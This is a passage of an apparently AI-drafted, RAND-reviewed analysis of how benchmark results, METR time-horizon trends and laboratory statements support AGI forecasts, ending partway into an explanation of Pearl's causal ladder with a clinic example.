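# Robust reasoning and causal understanding in language models: the evidence and the AGI forecasts built on it

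## What the forecasts claim and what the tests are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, although definitions vary considerably. The leading candidates are built around a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text, computer code or instructions for other software. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that some leaders of the laboratories that make these systems expect AGI within one to four years. Language models drafted this review, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, checked and revised it.

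Much of the support for such dates comes from test results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that language models score above human level on so many tests that some researchers worry about running out of hard ones. But the forecasts are about work that nobody has written a test for, such as running a laboratory or working out why a product failed. Many experiments bear on whether skill on the tests extends to such work, but the question is still open.

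### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network processes a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The procedure makes small adjustments to the numbers, repeated over a vast body of text, which bring the average penalty down.

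People wrote most of that text, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that a well-trained model can therefore serve as a model of how people actually use language. Some researchers think the training yields much more. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A network that ranks "shattered" as a likely next word after "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it" may have learned how glass behaves or only which words tend to appear together, and the right prediction alone does not show which.

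A second stage of training produces reasoning models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a network of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it must answer at once, because it can then use only a fixed amount of computation. Writing out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought, lets it use more. Developers typically train the model on selected examples of written-out reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training strengthens whatever tended to lead to correct answers. This kind of training produced OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. It suits mathematics and code well because programs can check the answers easily. Models get less of this practice on tasks whose answers are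 harder to check, such as explaining why a shop lost its customers.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some ability. For example, GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. Its task is to answer word problems from primary-school arithmetic, and its scoring rule gives credit only for an exact match with the right number. How well a test represents the ability it is meant to measure is called its construct validity. The term comes from psychology, which also studies things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and personality.

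Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the articles (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so it is a poor guide to the newest evaluations.

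Even a well-designed benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). A system much better at mathematics could score at most 2.4 points higher. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release.

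Models can also score well for reasons other than the ability being tested. One is contamination, which occurs when the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Models have done markedly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the originals had leaked. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, since developers gather text from the same internet where researchers publish their tests.

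A shortcut is a surface pattern that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is supposed to require. Suppose the writer of a multiple-choice exam tends to make the correct option the longest, because correct statements need qualifications. A model that always picks the longest option will do well without using the question. Fresh questions from the same writer would expose contamination but not this shortcut, which would still work on them. A test can catch the shortcut only if it breaks the pattern, for instance by making the wrong options longer.

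### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this definition in *The Myth of AGI* and argue that current definitions mainly serve the economic interests of the people offering them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, divides it into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychological tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

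The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a higher bar within the occupations it covers, but leaves out physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing. A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the term AGI used to cover physical jobs too, such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field narrowed it when robotics fell behind.

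*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which grades a system on both capability and generality. A system can easily rate high on one and low on the other. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's scheme puts current systems at "emerging AGI", below "competent AGI". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, uses a much looser standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he declared AGI achieved because an AI agent might create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, though in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

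Two people could agree on what every AI system can do today and what future systems will do each year, and still disagree about when AGI arrives. If one uses Huang's definition and the other uses the Forecasting Research Institute's, the first will say AGI is already here and the second will give a date perhaps decades away, though neither has made a mistake about the technology. Real disputes have followed this pattern. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the response to a research team's 2023 claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

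The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors of AI papers, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply. In the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave even odds of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap is strange, because a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date allows for economic deployment, but the question concerns only what people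 could build. AI Impacts is unsure why the gap is so wide. Anyone quoting a date from this survey should include the question it answers.

### From test scores to a forecast

Definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition. Writing out a forecast from test scores as an argument shows part of the reason. The argument is that scores have risen at a certain rate and will keep rising, and that a system with high enough scores will be able to do the work that AGI requires, so AGI will arrive at about the time scores reach that level.

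A chart of past benchmark scores supports a forecast's claim about the trend in scores, but not its claim about the work AI will be able to do. The claim about work rests on a separate premise, that measured skill carries over to unmeasured work. Without that premise, even a perfect score on every existing benchmark would not establish when AGI will arrive. Forecasters who start from computing power or investment also need a premise that links the quantity they track to the work they predict.

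Some evidence suggests that people disagree more about this premise than about the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well, and the later group's small edge was not statistically significant. People can evidently have similar expectations for the next year's scores and still differ by decades about AGI. The comparison covered only one year, though, and the groups might still disagree about scores further out.

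In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, by which they mean flexible competence in new situations. Agüera y Arcas and Stanford University's Peter Norvig argued nearly the opposite in a 2023 essay, claiming that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Both positions make claims about how models handle new situations, which experiments can probe.

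Robustness tests check, on a small scale, the premise that skill on test questions carries over to other work. A researcher takes a question that a model answers correctly, changes it in a controlled way and checks whether the model still gets it right. If renaming the people in a word problem lowers accuracy, it looks doubtful that the skill would carry over to a very different kind of work. If accuracy holds, the premise has passed one more test, though the altered question is still a test question and differs from everyday work. The premise may also hold for some kinds of work and not others. Skill might carry over from programming puzzles to real software but hardly at all to managing a team.

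### Robust reasoning, causal understanding and common sense

Reasoning is robust when the answer stays the same as irrelevant details change and changes when relevant ones do. If a recipe for four people needs two eggs, a cook serving eight needs four, whatever the colour of the kitchen. A cook who changes the number because the kitchen is a different colour, or who still says four when there are twelve guests, has not understood the problem.

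Causal understanding is the ability to tell what produces what, and so to judge what would follow from an action. People carrying umbrellas are a good sign of rain. Handing out umbrellas on a dry morning will not bring any. Someone who knew only that umbrellas and rain go together could forecast the weather from a window and would still have no idea how to change it. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl has arranged such questions into a formal ladder.)

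Common-sense inference means drawing the unstated everyday conclusions that most people draw at once. In an example Millière and Rathkopf give from the WinoGrande benchmark, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because the *blank* were too big. Readers fill in "glow sticks" without noticing that they have reasoned, even though the sentence doesn't state any rule about things fitting inside other things.

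Knowing a causal fact is different from working one out. A model can complete the sentence "Smoking causes" correctly because people worked out the answer decades ago and it now appears in countless documents. But suppose a factory has just introduced a solvent nobody has studied. Workers who handle it fall ill more often than their colleagues, but the manager gives that job only to the oldest staff. No document contains the answer to whether the solvent makes them ill. To work it out, one has to see that age could account for the illness, and then think of a comparison that would tell the two explanations apart, such as workers of the same age with and without the solvent.

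Knowledge helps here too, since one must already know that older people fall ill more often. Most practical problems mix recall with reasoning in this way, which makes the two hard to separate in a test. Bean and colleagues point out this problem in common-sense benchmarks and recommend testing the background knowledge on its own first, then adjusting the scores for what a model did not know. The same precaution makes sense for causal questions. A forecast that AI will soon do original research depends heavily on AI being able to reason about causes that are new to it, because research deals with facts that nobody has yet written down.

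### Why a single result proves little

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, and a nervous student who knows the material may fail. Millière and Rathkopf apply both possibilities to language models. A model that had memorized a giant table of sums would pass many arithmetic tests without being able to add, because it could not answer a sum outside the table.

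Their examples of misleading failure are less familiar. In one experiment, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Another example is the sentence about the jars. An experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering at first preferred "jars" for the blank, but settled on "glow sticks" when given more repetitions.

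So neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also argues. Evidence builds up when researchers test many versions of a question, give people and models the same help, and check whether the errors are related to the ability in dispute. Still, circumstances don't excuse every failure. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the best scores came from outputs that the model seldom produced, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to. Someone asking only whether the ability exists could fairly count that as a yes, but an employer who needs the accounts finished on time would not choose that model.

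## How the laboratories build their near-term forecasts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all given rough dates for AGI or something close to it. Their evidence differs, but all three forecasts follow the same five steps. Each laboratory defines a target, picks a quantity that has been growing, such as the length of task a model can finish, and extends that growth until it reaches the level the target seems to require. It then moves the date earlier, because AI that helps with AI research should speed up that growth. Finally, it assumes that AI systems will acquire any abilities they still lack along the way.

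The choice of trend depends on the premise that measured skill carries over to unmeasured work. The last step of the argument also depends on it, because there is no trend to extend for an ability that no test measures.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecasts "powerful AI" rather than AGI. Its March 2025 submission to the White House science office describes a system with four properties (Anthropic, 2025). The system matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface that a person doing digital work can use. It can reason through a complex task for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It can also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026),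 adds that the company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The forecast date for powerful AI varies between documents. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic's submission has it emerging "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". When Anthropic announced the submission on its website, it wrote "we expect", gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the claim to Amodei's essay. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out the mismatch in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-four chance can honestly say that it could happen, but "we expect" suggests better than even odds. The submission also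 states without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads that as a probability of perhaps 80%.

Amodei extrapolates from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He says models improve at essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure", which leaves out any skills that nobody can measure. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that powerful AI would probably follow if the scaling laws held for only another year or two. His 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date, so the early end of his range is now roughly a year later.

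Each essay gives the feedback step more prominence. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI that designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The obvious remaining gap is what researchers call taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the time. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic lists it, along with alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend), among the things that are still hardest for AI.

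Policy now also affects the forecast date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he thinks today's AI cannot build its successor unaided but may soon be able to. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on future models, except for safety research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. To produce powerful AI in early 2027, Anthropic will therefore probably need to use a model it has already trained or complete an unusually quick training run.

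### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clearest dates are for automating AI research, a narrower target than AGI. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented this as an internal goal and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong", in remarks that Greenblatt quotes. Greenblatt finds it unclear whether OpenAI meant a goal or a forecast, which matters because a company may sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier stage, the "automated research intern". The intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The automated researcher would also have to choose its tasks.

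According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company "70 to 80% there" on AGI and thought it extremely clear that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years. He expects it to be "jagged", meaning far better at some things than others, but good enough to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. That is an easier target than the one in OpenAI's charter, which also includes work done away from a computer. It is hard to know what the percentage measures. Nobody has a list of the parts of AGI and how long each will take, so the percentage can't be used to estimate when the rest will be done.

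Brockman's evidence for the trend came mostly from experience. He described new models going from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and an engineer's design document that one model could not implement but a later one could. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI has more recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average training penalty per word, described earlier. An average penalty of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that predicting each word is about as uncertain as guessing a coin toss. Perplexity does not saturate as an exam does, but it is an even less direct measure of the work in the forecast than an exam score, because a small fall might come from better reasoning or just from better knowledge of how people punctuate.

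Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in about 2030. In autumn 2024 he spoke of ten years, but in January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. In public talks and interviews he has said that current systems lack continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. Continual learning means acquiring new skills after training ends, as an employee does in a new job. He considers models inconsistent because they can solve an olympiad problem and then fail at something elementary. He has also said that current systems do not yet come up with original questions or hypotheses that begin a new line of science.

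If one of those abilities requires a method that nobody has invented, we can't predict from past scores when it will arrive. Hassabis's date therefore includes a guess about the pace of invention, and he leaves the basis of that guess largely implicit. Anthropic sets out the target, the trend and the feedback loop, but implicitly assumes that the trend will close the gaps. OpenAI publishes a target and a date but leaves most of the connection between them unexplained. Google seems to share the belief in feedback. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

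### How METR measures and extends a time horizon

The trend that comes up most often in these arguments is the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, developed it as a measure that would not run out as quickly as exam scores do. METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time:

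*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b*(log₂ *t* − log₂ *H*)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people a time *t*, and *b* measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task takes a person, though the model may need only a few minutes.

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs, and the time horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. Extending METR's trend in late 2025, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks about 50% of the time and 3-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.57. On the same curve, the model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of little more than an hour. A company could give such a model two days' work if the result were easy to check, but this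 would be unwise if a mistake might go unnoticed for a month.

To turn the horizon into a forecast, one assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

*H*₀ is the horizon today, *t* is now the time since then, and *d* is the doubling time. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.8 doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) gave three doubling times, one for each period over which it fitted the trend.

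| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | Early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | Early 2028 |

The same measurements therefore give dates a year apart, depending on how much of the past one extrapolates from. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would give a date of about May 2027. All three of METR's rates come from its January 2026 table. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the fastest rate in particular may be somewhat too fast.

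The level the curve has to reach is a bigger problem. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. The extrapolation runs to 167 hours, or one working month, which is more than ten times that limit. A month may not be the right endpoint either. If the target is a working year, about 2,000 hours, the same starting point takes 7.4 doublings and the dates run from late 2027 to early 2030. Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Someone who spends an afternoon fixing a program usually knows what would count as success, but during a year-long project they may have to abandon the original aim and persuade colleagues to accept a new one.

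### What Anthropic's date would have required

Greenblatt tried to make the "we expect" version of Anthropic's forecast checkable. On his reading, powerful AI should be able to fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and development, so that progress would continue without human help at least as fast as it would with human labour. In most relevant sciences, it should be able to do the same for the remote work of any given company or laboratory. It should also be able to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He also had to guess how confident Anthropic was in the forecast, and put it at about 50%.

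His own estimate was about 6%. He reached it partly by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. To do this, he compressed the timeline in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He judged that late 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, which comes 27 months before its equivalent of powerful AI. Only 17 months remained before March 2027, so everything had to happen in about 60% of the time. The table gives the resulting milestones. A speed-up of two means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers do everything, including meetings, twice as fast.

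| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Succeeds half the time at engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually succeeds at two-week tasks, such as writing efficient software to run a large model on an Amazon chip |
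| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually succeeds at tasks of many months, and in 90% of cases at tasks of a few weeks; can replace a junior research engineer with a little management |
| December 2026 | Far beyond September | Fully or almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Fully or almost fully automates AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not applicable | Meets the definition of powerful AI |

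The main reason for the low estimate was that existing trends implied later dates. METR's trend implied that models would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2026, whereas the timeline required a model that could take over research engineering entirely. Greenblatt also expected models to do worse on real tasks inside a company than on METR's tasks, which are easier to check. METR compares models with good engineers, but full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. He also expected full automation to require many awkward skills that hardly matter for most work but become essential once a company has no engineers.

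He thinks AI will probably speed up its own development well beyond the old trend eventually, but that this will happen late. He estimates that making engineers ten times faster would speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. That would happen if, for example, engineering took up 46% of a research cycle and the rest went on things that AI engineers cannot hurry, such as waiting for experiments to run. With engineering ten times faster, the cycle would take 0.54 + 0.046 of its old length, or about 59%, making it 1.7 times as fast, and even infinitely fast engineering would make it only about 1.85 times as fast.

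Other objections depended on the trend breaking within a year, perhaps because each doubling took less time than the one before, companies learned to use reinforcement learning much better, or somebody made a major discovery. Greenblatt thought breakthroughs large enough to change the trend came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. Models had been able to do software work on their own, even badly, for only about 18 months, and so short a trend is weak evidence against a rapid rise. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

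### How the milestones compare with 2026

Greenblatt's own forecast was that December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row of the table, with near day-long tasks and a speed-up of about 1.75. He also suggested halving METR's 50% horizon to estimate the length of a company's own engineering tasks that AI can do. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. Half of that is at least eight hours, or one working day, so on this measure AI reached the March milestone on time, about nine months before Greenblatt expected. However, the result is at the limit of what METR can measure and the conversion was a guess, so neither is very reliable.

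The later milestones, by contrast, look too early. The timeline called for two-week tasks by June, which would correspond to a METR horizon of about 160 hours, ten times the March figure. Reaching that in three months would have required the horizon to double every four weeks, but Anthropic itself reported in June that it was doubling every four months. For September the timeline called for tasks of many months, but that month OpenAI announced an AI intern that could do tasks of a few days. For December it called for the near-complete automation of research engineering. Anthropic has put Claude in the lead on only about a quarter of its AI research and development work, and when Amodei called for a speed limit in November, he treated full self-improvement as still to come. The speed-ups are harder to judge, because companies publish figures for code far more readily than for the value of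 an engineer's time.

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt predicted but, at least from June onward, slower than Anthropic's date required. He had considered this case in advance, and thought that he should then move his own expectations earlier and that Anthropic should probably move its expectations later. Anthropic's forecast has not failed yet, because its date is early 2027, but meeting it would now require a large jump in capabilities within a few months, and nothing in this year's progress suggests one is coming.

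Amodei made one intermediate prediction that people could test sooner. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant. By late 2025 Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, though he found the details complicated. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026), citing Anthropic's June account, reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase. The two figures probably count different things. By either figure, the 90% prediction came close to true at Anthropic, the company most likely to fulfil it, but some months late.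 The prediction of "essentially all" by March 2026 was too strong even there.

The prediction missed, but most programmers in early 2025 would have been startled by 80% by mid-2026. Still, the figure is a poor measure of progress towards powerful AI. Greenblatt observes that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20 to 40% faster when Claude was probably already writing most of their committed code. Fortune also reports that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but that may include a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

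### The case for taking the dates seriously

In 2025, Benjamin Todd set out one of the fullest arguments for near-term AGI. He thought the leaders of AI companies were probably too optimistic, but that the evidence was good enough to take them very seriously. He argued that four causes of AI progress could continue until at least 2028: training larger base models, using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, letting them think for longer about each problem, and building software that lets them carry out tasks with many steps.

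The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Better algorithms made each unit about three times as effective each year, so effective computing power grew about twelvefold a year. Five years at that rate multiplies it by about 250,000. Todd estimated a 300,000-fold increase between GPT-4 and a model of about 2028. He considered this as large a jump as the one to GPT-4 from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs.

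Reinforcement learning had even more room to grow. Todd estimated that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on this stage of training for R1, so a large company could spend a thousand times as much. Developers can also train each new model on the previous model's correct solutions, and the new model can then attempt harder problems. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer. By late 2024 o1 scored 70%, about level with those experts.

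Todd extended the time-horizon trend to tasks of several weeks by 2028, which is close to the slowest row of the extrapolation above, and progress since his forecast has been faster. He also argued that spending on chips and researchers cannot keep multiplying much beyond 2030, so either AI will become good enough to accelerate its own development by about then, or its progress will probably slow considerably.

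The argument is harder to refute than a simple claim about AGI because AI only has to be good at AI research for the feedback loop to start. Much of that research is programming, which reinforcement learning suits well. The jump from coding tests to AI engineering is much smaller than the jump from coding tests to running a hospital. If AI systems doing this engineering could then find ways to give models the missing abilities, the trend would not need to cover those abilities.

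The argument then depends on a narrower claim, that progress in AI research comes mainly from the parts AI does well. The obvious doubts are that progress may also be limited by research taste and by the supply of computing power for experiments. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the gap between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI would be more than a year, and said it could be as long as four. Todd himself allowed that AI might never overcome its trouble with vague, long-running work that depends on a lot of context, in which case it would remain a very useful tool. R&D World quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus making a more basic objection, that scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature and may stop holding, as Moore's law did. He is right that nothing guarantees they will continue, but the years they have already held are some evidence that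 they will hold for another.

### Do the companies believe their own dates?

Anyone selling AI gains when investors believe that AGI is close. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. No ordinary software business could plausibly claim a market that size, so the AGI forecast is part of the company's pitch to investors. Marcus describes the industry as a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being near.

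The companies' warnings appear to point the other way. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and asked for laws that would let the government block unsafe models. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay loses ground. Amodei claims that the company has given up revenue or parts of its lead many times for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

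Yet even a call for restraint can serve a company's commercial interests. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour firms that can afford many lawyers and would let incumbents keep out new competitors. His own company would also benefit if regulators left the industry alone. Long forecasts, short forecasts, warnings and complaints about warnings can all serve somebody's interests, so motive doesn't help much in deciding who is right. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, probably comes closest to the truth. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him as finding "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June report.

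Motive matters for claims that outsiders cannot check. A company that reports how much of its code AI writes chooses what to count and when to publish, so readers have reason to discount the figure. They have less reason to discount METR's measurements, and none to discount the arithmetic of doubling times, whoever cites it. Greenblatt was not selling AGI and still thought it more likely than not that systems at least as capable as powerful AI would exist within ten years.

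A laboratory's spending is better evidence of whether it believes its forecasts than its essays are. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, the host asked Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company that believed its own dates. The question is fair, but a company can believe its forecast and still buy cautiously. If it orders enough chips for a breakthrough in 2027 and the breakthrough comes in 2029, it still has to pay for them in 2027.

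## What theory says about learning causes from text

Original research means finding new causes, but language models learn mostly by reading, not by acting on the world and seeing what happens. Judea Pearl, who devised the ladder of causal questions, has argued on mathematical grounds that a system trained this way cannot reason about causes. If he is right, such models will still lack this ability even as their test scores rise. The mathematics is sound, and most of the dispute is about whether it applies to systems that learn by reading.

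### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes mathematically how each quantity in a situation is determined. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: the variables the model explains, background variables it leaves unexplained, a function for each explained variable that computes its value from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

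Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. The doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The table gives the share who recover.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 30% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |

To write this as a structural causal model, give each patient three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, which stand for everything the model leaves out. The equations are then:

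- *S* = 1 (severe) if *U*₁ < 0.5, and otherwise 0
- *X* = 1 (treated) if *U*₂ < 0.8 for a severe patient or *U*₂ < 0.2 for a mild one, and otherwise 0
- *Y* = 1 (recovers) if *U*₃ < *r*, and otherwise 0, where *r* is the patient's recovery rate from the table

In these equations, treatment can affect recovery but not vice versa. *U*₃ works like a patient's hidden weakness. A severely ill patient whose *U*₃ is 0.4 recovers only if treated, because 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

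### The three levels of the causal ladder

The lowest level of Pearl's ladder is observation, which covers questions of the form P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to have a certain value. Of 1,000 patients, the clinic treats 500. Of these, 400 are severe and 200 of them recover, while 100 are mild and 90 of them recover, so P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 1) is 290/500, or 0.58. Of the 500 untreated patients, 100 are severe and 30 of them recover, while 400 are mild and 320 of them recover, so P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = 0) is 350/500, or 0.70. Treatment helps both severe and mild patients, but treated patients recover less often overall because the doctors mostly treat severe cases.

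The next level is action, with questions of the form P(*Y* | do(*X*)). The do-operator replaces the equation for *X* with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone, so treatment no longer depends on severity. A randomized trial does this physically, as *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) notes, since a coin toss rather than a doctor decides who gets the drug. The clinic could also get the answer from its records if it knew that severity was the only thing affecting both treatment and recovery. It would then use the adjustment formula:

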